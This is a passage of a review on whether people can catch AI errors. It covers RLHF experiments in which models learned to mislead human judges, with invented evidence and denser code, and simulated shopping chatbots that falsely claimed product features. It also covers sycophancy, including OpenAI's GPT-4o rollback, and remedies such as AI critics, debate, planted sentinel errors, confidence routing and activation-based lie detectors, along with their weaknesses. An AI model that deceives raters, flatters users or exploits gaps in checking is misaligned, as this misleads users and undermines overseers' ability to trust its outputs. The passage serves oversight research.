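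Even knowledgeable people may find some of the errors that remain in strong models hard to detect. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* reports nearly perfect scores on multiple-choice questions. The remaining errors were concentrated in questions that required updating probabilities given new evidence and questions about unsettled science. On the hardest questions, models from different families often gave the same wrong answer, so asking a second model might not expose the mistake.

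## Does training on human approval make wrong answers more convincing?

In Pang and colleagues' experiment with image descriptions, training for correctness alone made a model's remaining errors harder to spot. Training on human approval could make errors even harder to spot, because it rewards a wrong answer whenever a rater accepts it. Testing this requires people to judge a model's wrong answers before and after the training. Wen, Zhong and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024, published at ICLR in 2025). People approved many more wrong answers after the training, but critics later found problems in the setup that make the size of the effect doubtful.

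### Timed judges and two tasks

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They kept only the right answer and the most popular wrong one from each question's four options. Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, chose one and argued for it. For the programming task, the open model Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote Python solutions to problems from APPS, a set of difficult coding exercises. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem, which averaged 34 per problem.

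Both tasks have known answers, but the main training runs rewarded something closer to human approval. The researchers trained the reading model once with a task-specific reward model, which had learned from human judgments of arguments about such passages. They also trained it once with a general reward model, which had learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two chatbots' answers.

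Human judgments of programs were too few to fit a reward model, so training rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. People checking programs in a pilot study had also relied on simple tests, writing 2.4 per program on average. The two-test reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

Thirty-five experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers in the reading task. They could see the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. Neither group knew whether an output came from the original model or the trained one, and both earned more for correct verdicts.

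In the table below, an output counts as approved if the judge gave it more than a 50% chance of being correct. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs that judges approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
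| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column is the miss rate. The paper's headline increases of 24.1% and 18.3% are the percentage-point rises in the top and bottom rows. The models' accuracy barely changed. Judges did worse than chance when the model had been trained with the task-specific reward model.

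The table also implies how many more wrong outputs the judges accepted, assuming accuracy stayed exactly the same. Each additional wrong output they accept adds one to both approvals and wrong verdicts, while each additional right output they reject subtracts one from approvals and adds one to wrong verdicts. The number of additional wrong outputs accepted is therefore half the sum of the increases in approvals and wrong verdicts. Per 100 outputs, that is about 11 with the task-specific reward model, 8 with the general one and 14 in programming.

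Less careful checking does not explain these results. Judges of the reading task used their full three minutes on answers from both versions of the model. Judges of the programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Most judges (between 71% and 90%, depending on the setting) made more mistakes when judging the trained model's work. The programming result is the least statistically certain (p = 0.049) because it depends on only ten people.

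The judges' comments suggest that the reading model's arguments became more consistent after training. The original model also invented evidence, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant, and one of its arguments began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained model defended a wrong answer about open-access publishing with invented statistics, and a judge cited those statistics as a reason to agree.

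The trained programming model wrote programs with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges had to rely more on their own tests. In one example, its program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clearer layout made the mistake easy to find.

In an appendix, Wen and colleagues report the results of rewarding true correctness instead. Judges checked outputs for 160 of the questions. Accuracy improved, and false approvals rose much less than under the flawed rewards, which suggests that those rewards caused most of the problem.

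The reading result is partly due to poor arguments, though. The correctness reward did not encourage the model to explain itself well, so judges often chose "unsure", which counts as withholding approval. In programming, judges became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

### Stories that the models never saw

Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll found problems in this experiment's code while trying to build on it. During training, neither reward model in the reading task received the story in question. Each received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was right. The critics say the paper never mentions this. An appendix table does list the task-specific reward model's inputs without the story, but it is easy to overlook.

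During training, the model saw only the first 482 tokens of the story, about a tenth of an average passage. The critics used GPT-4o to check whether these openings contained enough information to answer the questions. It classified 88.6% of the training set and 86.4% of the validation set as insufficient. If the model could work out 12% of the answers and had to guess the rest, it would get about 56% right. Beyond that, it could earn more reward only by arguing more persuasively. When the critics reran the original code, the trained model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

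That rerun reproduced the original pattern, in which reward rose during training while accuracy slipped. The critics then made three changes:

- They gave the full story to both the reward model and the model in training.
- They replaced Llama-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B, which can process much longer texts.
- They revised the prompts, so that the model reasoned before it answered and the reward model had instructions to distrust unverified quotations.

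Accuracy now rose from about 49% to 72%. In another run, the critics kept the new model and prompts but cut the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as reward rose. So most of the gain in accuracy came from access to the story, while the newer model or the revised prompts were enough to prevent the decline.

The critics reran only one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward model, and did not use human judges. Their rerun shows that training can make a model more accurate, but not whether its remaining errors also become more convincing. Both could happen at once. If the miss rate still rose from 46.7% to 70.2% while accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, judges would approve about 20 wrong answers per 100 answers, down from 24. The miss rate would have to reach 85% for judges to approve as many wrong answers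 as before.

The programming task had milder problems. The training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that judges found hard to follow. The critics did not rerun this task but say they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

### The reply, and what remains

Wen's group replied that the reward models' flaws were intentional, meant to simulate supervision by people who cannot check a long article in the time they have. They did not prompt the model to deceive anyone or reward deception directly. They also said that popular training software commonly truncates texts, and that many companies may lack the computing power to train on long ones.

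The comparison with hurried people is only partly convincing. The judges in the experiment had the passage and three minutes to search it, while the reward models had no access to it. The task-specific reward model was trained on human judgments from an earlier study, whose judges also lacked the full story. But according to the critics, those judges had other help, such as a tool that marked whether quotations were genuine, and the reward model was trained to imitate their verdicts without that help.

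The finding about people still holds after the critique. When training rewarded plausible arguments and gave the model little chance to become more accurate, its false arguments became more convincing to people paid to find the truth. The evidence that standard RLHF has this effect is much weaker. In the critics' rerun, training on approval made the model more accurate once both models had the story. The original effect sizes are therefore a poor guide to what a competent developer should expect.

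Neither experiment covers the most common case, in which raters could check a source but read only part of it. The original setup may also be more realistic for some questions than the critics acknowledge. When the model lacks the information to answer and the rater has no time to look it up, the rater has to judge a guess by how it sounds. This is harder for a developer to fix than a truncated story, although the developer can reward "I don't know" as an answer.

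### Shoppers who could not check

Another experiment avoids part of the critics' objection, because the model had all the information it needed to be honest. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers in a simulated store, with a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, playing the shopper. The chatbot saw a table of features for three products, while the shopper saw at most their prices. The shopper chose a product and rated the service before learning whether the product had the feature it wanted.

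Each outcome also had a true value to the simulated shopper, which was −1 if the product lacked the required feature, 0 if the shopper bought nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on the price. As training went on, the shopper's satisfaction rose while the average true value fell below zero. In one example, the trained chatbot claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. The false claims raised satisfaction because the shopper could not check them before rating. When the shopper instead learned the outcome before rating, satisfaction and true value rose together.

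*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such chatbots claimed that the cheapest product had the feature the shopper wanted. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

| What the chatbot's table showed | Claimed the feature, before training | Claimed the feature, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

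After training, the chatbot made the claim most of the time, whatever its table showed. The researchers also used the probabilities the model assigned to multiple-choice answers to estimate what it took to be true. They concluded that training had not made the model much more confused about the products, but had made its claims depend less on what it took to be true. If they are right, training can produce hallucinations even about facts the model has been given.

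The two papers used the same trained models, so the second is not an independent replication of the first. The raters were also simulated and could not check a product's features before rating. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what happens when raters can't check anything, but weak evidence about raters who check some of the time. In a separate online study, real people were more satisfied and made better choices with the chatbots trained on feedback given after the outcome.

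### Confident wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether confident wording makes people miss more errors. They used hidden instructions to make several models write some answers cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and others authoritatively and persuasively. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers carefully checked a smaller sample themselves. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused the request.

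| Style of answer | Answers that crowdworkers marked as factually wrong | Answers that the researchers marked as factually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in assertive answers, although the researchers found the most errors there. If the researchers' sample was typical, crowdworkers caught at most about 9% of the errors in assertive answers and at most 57% of those in cautious ones. These are upper limits because some of the errors crowdworkers reported may not have been real.

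That sample had only about 60 answers in each style, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6%, about 1.6 standard errors, could be chance. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, which left less room for errors. The crowdworkers' figures are more reliable because they cover about five times as many answers. If the true error rate was the same in every style, confident wording still led the crowdworkers to report fewer errors.

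The crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they probably had little time to do so. They earned £0.60 for checking a pair of answers for seven kinds of error, and their median pay was over £13 an hour, which suggests they spent less than three minutes on each pair.

Crowdworkers also struggled to separate factual accuracy from their general impression of an answer. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer to a different question, which was irrelevant but no more likely to be false. The crowdworkers still marked more factual errors in these answers.

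A different group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of each answer, as raters do in RLHF. Their ratings correlated strongly with assertiveness (0.68), and factual errors lowered ratings much less than refusals to answer did. Training on such ratings would reward a model for sounding confident.

There is less evidence that training has made models more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Command 52B at the same rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because the two models differ in many other ways. Two of the three researchers worked at Cohere, which makes Command.

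### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy produces errors that the user is especially unlikely to catch. If someone asks for help explaining a false claim they believe, an answer that accepts the claim will look right to them. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises research by Sharma and colleagues on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons. People were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and optimising a model for predicted preferences sometimes made it agree with the user rather than tell the truth.

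Shapira and colleagues note that sycophancy is unusual among models' faults because it often gets worse after preference training, which is supposed to reduce such faults. This does not show, however, that people miss the resulting errors. Sharma and colleagues did test this on people, but Wen and colleagues point out that the model in those tests had explicit instructions to deceive participants.

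### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the votes.

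Before OpenAI released the update, some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. They were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. Its other tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI gave those results more weight than the testers' doubts and released the update, which it later called "the wrong call".

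The trial with users was very unlikely to expose the problem, because OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, choices between two answers, and patterns of use. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will do better on these measures as well as in training. The testers could judge the model by some other standard, but their unease was too vague to stop the release.

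OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

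Fluri, Chandna and Carroll accept that optimising for user feedback has misled people in deployed products, but treat feedback from paid raters as a separate matter. This is reasonable because users can vote for whatever pleases them, whereas paid raters follow written instructions and have less reason to reward flattery aimed at someone else. Developers can also test paid raters and replace careless ones, as Wen's group did when it screened its judges. These differences don't help a paid rater who can't tell whether a confident answer is true.

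The episode is also indirect evidence about hallucinations, because OpenAI reported no change in the rate of factual errors. At the time, the company used hallucination tests mainly to track progress, and a poor result did not directly block a release. After the rollback, it promised to treat hallucination, deception and similar problems as reasons to stop a launch, even when user trials looked good.

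## Can assistance, audits and better pay restore detection?

Any remedy that keeps people as checkers has to suit the reason they miss errors. Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, its expert testers sensed that something was off but could not say what. They were already looking, so paying them to look harder might not have helped. More information, by contrast, would do little for a lawyer who never opens the cases cited in a brief.

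### Critics that point out mistakes

In 2024 OpenAI tested CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, as a helper for its raters. It reads a question and an answer, usually one containing computer code, and comments on possible mistakes. Such a helper could make up for raters' lapses of attention as well as gaps in their knowledge.

To train the critic described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI had contractors add subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written and describe each one. It also asked them to confirm that the current version of the critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained the critic on those rankings with RLHF. Because the contractors knew where the bug was, they could easily tell whether a critique had found it.

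CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than experienced contractors, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. It also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than they did. When contractors could edit its critiques, they often deleted comments and less often added any. The edited reviews were more thorough than reviews people wrote alone. They contained fewer false alarms than CriticGPT's own reviews, but still more than those people wrote alone.

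False alarms matter more as models improve. Suppose a critic flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of correct ones. If 20% of answers are wrong, it flags 160 wrong and 160 correct answers per 1,000, so half of its warnings are genuine. If only 2% are wrong, it flags 16 wrong and 196 correct answers, so about one warning in 13 is genuine. Reviewers who notice this may start to ignore the critic.

OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, that person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who saw no critique gave "flawless" answers similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

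This comparison probably overstates the critic's advantage, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem. If it had reported problems in a quarter of the "flawless" answers, reviewing those would have uncovered faults in 6% of the total, the same as an ordinary second look. But that would have taken only a quarter as many reviews, so the critic could still save a lot of labour.

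McAleese and colleagues did not test whether a model trained on assisted ratings makes fewer errors. They warn that critics could introduce consistent biases of their own, and consistent mistakes do more harm in training than random ones.

### Showing people evidence or a verdict

Assistance can tell people what to conclude or only give them evidence to judge for themselves. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared the two in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. Crowdworkers judged claims, half of them true, that other people had written to be hard to verify. Some saw only the claim, some also saw ten Wikipedia passages, and some also saw ChatGPT's explanation of why the claim was true or false. ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

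| Help | Correct overall | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 61% | 49% | – |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |

Explanations were as useful as passages overall and took less than half the time. But when an explanation was wrong, people did worse than chance. People scored 8 points higher with explanations than with passages when the explanation was right, and 19 points lower when it was wrong, so explanations give better results on average if they are right more than about 70% of the time (19/27).

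By that calculation, a more accurate explainer would be better. But the calculation assumes that the explainer's mistakes are unrelated to those in the text, which is less likely when a model checks another model's answer. It also assumes that people wouldn't trust a more accurate explainer more.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) warns that if raters receive an answer with a persuasive explanation, they might always defer to the AI, which could cancel the benefit of involving a person.

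*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, looked for a form of help that avoids this. Raters judged sentences from real answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot. The helper broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. Separate groups of about 72 people saw different parts of this output. The table covers 280 sentences on which the helper was least confident. Its verdicts on these were only about 60% accurate.

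| What raters saw | Correct overall | Correct when the helper was right | Correct when the helper was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence only | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% follows from the other figures. Adding the reasoning and verdict made the help more useful when the helper was right but misled raters when it was wrong. Of the nine forms of help, only search results and quotations without reasoning or a verdict reliably raised overall accuracy. They give raters information they lack without requiring them to trust a conclusion. The paper reports accuracy, which also depends on how often raters wrongly rejected correct sentences, so the gain in detection may be larger or smaller than six points.

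The benefit disappeared in a later round, when raters from the same pool had more practice and their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Search results and quotations no longer helped them on the difficult sentences. Adding the reasoning, verdict and a confidence score made them less accurate than raters with no help. Developers who employ trained raters may therefore gain little from a helper like this one, and if they tested it only on beginners, they could easily mistake it for a success.

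### Two models arguing before a judge

In a debate, AI models argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides between them. Each side is meant to expose the other's false claims, which could help the judge catch errors too subtle to find alone and avoid trusting a single helper too much.

Jain and colleagues tested a one-round version in which raters saw two complete outputs from the helper, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. These raters were right 64.9% of the time, slightly less often than raters with no help, though that difference could be chance. They did reliably worse than raters who saw only search results and quotations.

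The opposing arguments stopped raters from following the helper when it was wrong, but also removed its benefit when it was right. Raters may have ignored the arguments, which were twice as long as any other form of help. The helper also had not been trained to argue both sides, so this was a weak test of debate.

Similarly, when Si and colleagues showed people ChatGPT's arguments for and against a claim side by side, people relied less on wrong explanations but were no more accurate than those who read Wikipedia passages.

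Earlier experiments reviewed by Jain and colleagues found that debate helps when the debaters have information the judge lacks, and does little otherwise. Raters often lack such information because they rarely have time to read a long source. But if both debaters have learned the same wrong date, neither can correct the other.

### Paying people to find planted errors

Better information helps only if checkers have a reason to use it. Paying them for accurate results becomes very expensive as errors become rare, so Yin and colleagues propose rewarding them for correcting planted errors, called sentinel items.

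Suppose a share ρ of tasks are sentinels, and the checker earns a bonus b for correcting one. As in their earlier model, effort e corrects an error with probability e and costs the checker e²/2. The expected gain is

ρbe − e²/2

By the same reasoning as before, the checker chooses

e = ρb

The AI's error rate does not appear in this formula, so with 5% sentinels and a bonus of 10, effort is 0.5 and the checker corrects half of all errors whether the AI is wrong 20% of the time or 1%. The average bonus is ρbe, or 0.25 per task. Paying for accuracy instead would cost 49.75 per task for the same effort at a 1% error rate.

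When the AI is nearly always right, a checker who approves everything will pass almost every random spot check, but will fail every sentinel.

The employer can use fewer sentinels if the bonus is larger. For example, 1% sentinels with a bonus of 50 produce the same effort at the same average cost. But people who dislike risk would respond less to a rare, large bonus. The employer must also pay for making the sentinels and for the time people spend on them.

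Yin and colleagues tested their method on survey responses and protein data, using the labels to estimate statistics. To reach the same precision as methods that ignored incentives, it needed about 80% less money for the survey responses and 70% less for the protein data. But the annotators were simulated and chose their effort as the theory predicts. The method still performed best in a further test where they made only a quarter to three quarters of that effort, though these simulations don't show how real people would respond.

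Two experiments with other kinds of bonus suggest that better pay may not restore detection. In one, Jain and colleagues offered some raters double their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. Unaided accuracy on the difficult sentences rose from 67.3% to 68.9%, which could be due to chance, and the offer didn't stop raters from following wrong verdicts. Perhaps most raters were already trying, and the sentences were too hard.

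In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) tried paying people for independent work. They asked 180 participants to identify objects in distorted photographs, either by accepting an AI's suggestion or by choosing to solve the task themselves. One group earned 6p for every correct answer. The other two earned 3p, plus a bonus for a correct answer when they had chosen to solve the task.

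| Bonus for solving | Accepted the AI's suggestion | Chose to solve but gave the AI's answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 17.1% | 64.3% |
| 3p on every image | 13.0% | 38.2% | 63.2% |
| 6p where the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 27.2% | 65.3% |

The bonuses changed behaviour far more than accuracy. The paper calls the one-point changes in accuracy highly significant, but each is less than one standard error even if every decision counts as an independent observation. Some participants admitted that when they already agreed with the AI, they chose to solve the task only to collect the bonus. Sentinels prevent this because copying the AI's output never earns the bonus.

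### Can people recognise a planted error?

The sentinel formula assumes that checkers can't tell which tasks are sentinels. If they think an ordinary task has a probability r of being a sentinel, their effort on it is rb. With a bonus of b = 10, their effort falls from 0.5 to 0.4 if their estimate of r falls from 5% to 4%. If they can recognise every sentinel without effort, they have no financial reason to check anything else.

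Yin and colleagues suggest two ways to make sentinels. An employer can alter correct outputs, which is easy to do in bulk but may leave recognisable signs. It can also reuse real mistakes that people caught in the past. These look natural, but they exclude errors that nobody noticed, so checkers could do well on sentinels and still miss the kinds of error that have always gone undetected.

In the CriticGPT project, bugs that contractors inserted were, on average, harder to find and more serious than bugs raters had previously caught in ChatGPT's answers. A detection rate for either kind may not apply to errors that are still undetected. Reusing an old model's mistakes to test raters is especially risky after an upgrade. If the new model's errors are subtler, as Pang and colleagues' experiment suggests, a quick look may catch enough of the old mistakes to earn the bonus but miss the new ones.

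Sentinels might also reduce the prevalence effect, a possibility Yin and colleagues do not consider. With sentinels added, a larger share of the answers a checker sees are wrong, so the checker should need less evidence to object. The next table applies the earlier signal detection formula, with d′ = 2, to a model that is wrong 2% of the time.

| Sentinels | Wrong answers, including sentinels | Detection rate | False alarms per 1,000 correct answers |
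|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 17% | 2 |
| 5% | 6.9% | 38% | 11 |
| 20% | 21.6% | 64% | 50 |

This would work even if checkers knew about the sentinels, as long as they couldn't identify them. Wolfe's group similarly helped searchers in its experiments by giving them short bursts of common targets. A 5% share of sentinels costs little in the incentive model but leaves most errors undetected here. The bonus might lower the threshold further, since it gives checkers more to lose by missing an error.

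### Sending doubtful answers to people

A developer can also raise the share of errors among the answers people review by automatically approving the answers least likely to be wrong. To do this, Jain and colleagues ran the model behind their helper 50 times on each sentence and used the share of valid verdicts that agreed as its confidence. If confidence was above 62%, they accepted the most common verdict. Otherwise, they used a majority vote of human raters.

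| Who judged the 1,918 sentences | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| People | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the doubtful 15% | 89.3% |
| The same, with search results and quotations for people | 91.3% |

People were less accurate than the AI overall but improved its results, because they were more accurate than it on the sentences where its confidence was low. Practice may explain part of the result in the final row, since people from earlier rounds could take part. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, which tends to exaggerate the benefit.

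The weakness of this method is that people never see the AI's confident mistakes. The paper's figures imply that confident mistakes made up just over half of the AI's wrong verdicts, and about three quarters of the wrong verdicts that remained under the best version of the method.

Sending only the doubtful answers to experts can offset the prevalence effect for those answers. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a detector flags 90% of the wrong answers and 5% of the others. Experts then receive 67 answers, of which 18 are wrong. Because 27% of the answers they check are wrong, rather than 2%, an ideal checker with a d′ of 2 would catch 69% of the errors among them instead of 17%. The checker would thus find about 12 of the original 20 errors by checking 67 answers instead of 1,000. This assumes that the flagged errors are no harder for people to recognise than the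 rest.

### A lie detector for training data

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, tests a way of assigning answers to labellers that is meant to stop training from rewarding convincing lies. The researchers fit a simple classifier to the model's internal activity, using answers labelled truthful or deceptive. During preference labelling, answers that the classifier flags go to a trusted, expensive labeller, and the rest go to a cheap one who is easier to fool. Both sets of labels are then used to train a reward model.

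The main result was that undetected deception fell from 34% in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 14% in one with 405 billion, with a detector set to catch 99% of deceptive answers. Truthful and deceptive answers were also more cleanly separated in the larger models' internal activity. Because the two figures compare models of different sizes, they do not show how much deception the detector prevented.

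The researchers measured the detector's 99% catch rate on the examples used for training, before the model had changed. If the detector had still caught 99% of lies afterwards, at most 1% of answers could have been undetected lies, not 14%. Either training favoured the lies the detector missed, or the detector worked less well on the model's own writing.

The method also became much less practical when the detector's training data differed from the data it had to classify. The next table shows how often detectors flagged truthful answers when set to catch 90% of deceptive ones.

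| Model | Detector trained on the same kind of data | Detector trained on other data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.3% | 3.7–14% |
| Qwen | 1.9% | 43–67% |

For Qwen, experts would have to review roughly half of the truthful answers, which defeats the purpose of selecting only suspicious ones. A cheaper version rejects flagged answers without consulting an expert. It worked almost as well when false alarms were rare, but it would penalise many truthful answers in a case like Qwen's.

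Deception is also much narrower than hallucination. The detector might help with the shopping chatbots that claimed product features their own tables ruled out. It probably would not catch a model that has learned a wrong date and repeats it, because nothing inside the model marks the date as false. In the FAR.AI tests, the conversation always contained enough information to expose the lie, and Hollinsworth and colleagues say a monitor that just reads the text would do better in that setting.

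### Answers that are easier to check

Developers can also change the answer itself so that checking takes less work. This helps with both effort and subtle errors. If checking costs ke²/2 instead of e²/2, a checker who earns R for each accurate output chooses an effort of

e = Rp/k

where p is the AI's error rate. With R = 2.5 and p = 0.01, effort is only 0.025 when k = 1. If the answer comes with its evidence and checking becomes ten times cheaper, effort rises to 0.25 for the same pay. The benefit also applies to reviewers whose employer has no sentinel scheme, and to ordinary users, whom nobody pays to check.

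Kirchner and colleagues' prover-verifier game is one way to train for this, with some loss of accuracy. But they tested it on school maths problems, where a reader can check each step without consulting anything else.

Factual answers need outside evidence, such as quoted sources. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, a program confirmed that every quotation the helper showed was word for word in its search results. The reading model in Wen and colleagues' study sometimes invented evidence to support a wrong answer, and a check like this would stop a model from doing so with made-up quotations. But the program could not check whether a source was reliable or supported the claim, and the raters saw a warning saying so.

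The six-point gain from search results and quotations suggests that quoted sources can help inexperienced raters. It does not show what would happen if the model that wrote the answer also chose the quotations. Training that model on raters' approval could teach it to choose genuine quotations that make a false claim look well supported. Pang and colleagues' penalty for errors that people miss would discourage this.

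### Costs and combinations

| Remedy | Cost | Measured gain | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI critic (McAleese and colleagues) | Reading false alarms | More thorough reviews; problems found in 24% of queried "flawless" answers | Most warnings may be false when errors are rare |
| Written explanation (Si and colleagues) | About a minute per claim | Accuracy rose from 59% to 74% | Accuracy was 35% when the explanation was wrong |
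| Search results and quotations (Jain and colleagues) | Searching and reading | Accuracy rose from 67.3% to 73.3% on difficult sentences | No reliable gain for practised raters |
| One-round debate (Jain and colleagues) | Twice as much text as other help | None | Raters may ignore the arguments |
| Sentinel items (Yin and colleagues) | Bonuses and planted errors | 70–80% lower cost, in simulation | Planted errors may differ from those people miss |
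| Bonus where the AI is unsure (Holstein and colleagues) | Slower work | Accuracy rose by one point, possibly by chance | People can copy the AI and still claim the bonus |
| Routing by confidence (Jain and colleagues) | Human checks on 15% of sentences | Accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3% | Nobody sees the AI's confident mistakes |
| Lie detector (Hollinsworth and colleagues) | Labelled examples and expert reviews | Undetected deception of 14% in the largest model, 34% in the smallest | Honest mistakes; many false alarms on unfamiliar data |
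| Checkable solutions (Kirchner and colleagues) | Some loss of accuracy | People judged correct solutions better | Selective evidence in factual answers |

Some of these remedies work well together, as routing and quotations did in Google DeepMind's experiment. Others can interfere. If a checker has an AI critic that finds a share c of the sentinels, they can collect those bonuses just by following the critic. Their own effort pays off only on the remaining sentinels, so it falls to

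e = (1 − c)ρb

With 5% sentinels and a bonus of 10, a critic that finds 80% of the sentinels reduces effort from 0.5 to 0.1. To restore it, the employer would have to raise the bonus fivefold or plant only errors that the critic misses, much as OpenAI asked its contractors to do when they inserted bugs. Both options become harder as critics improve.
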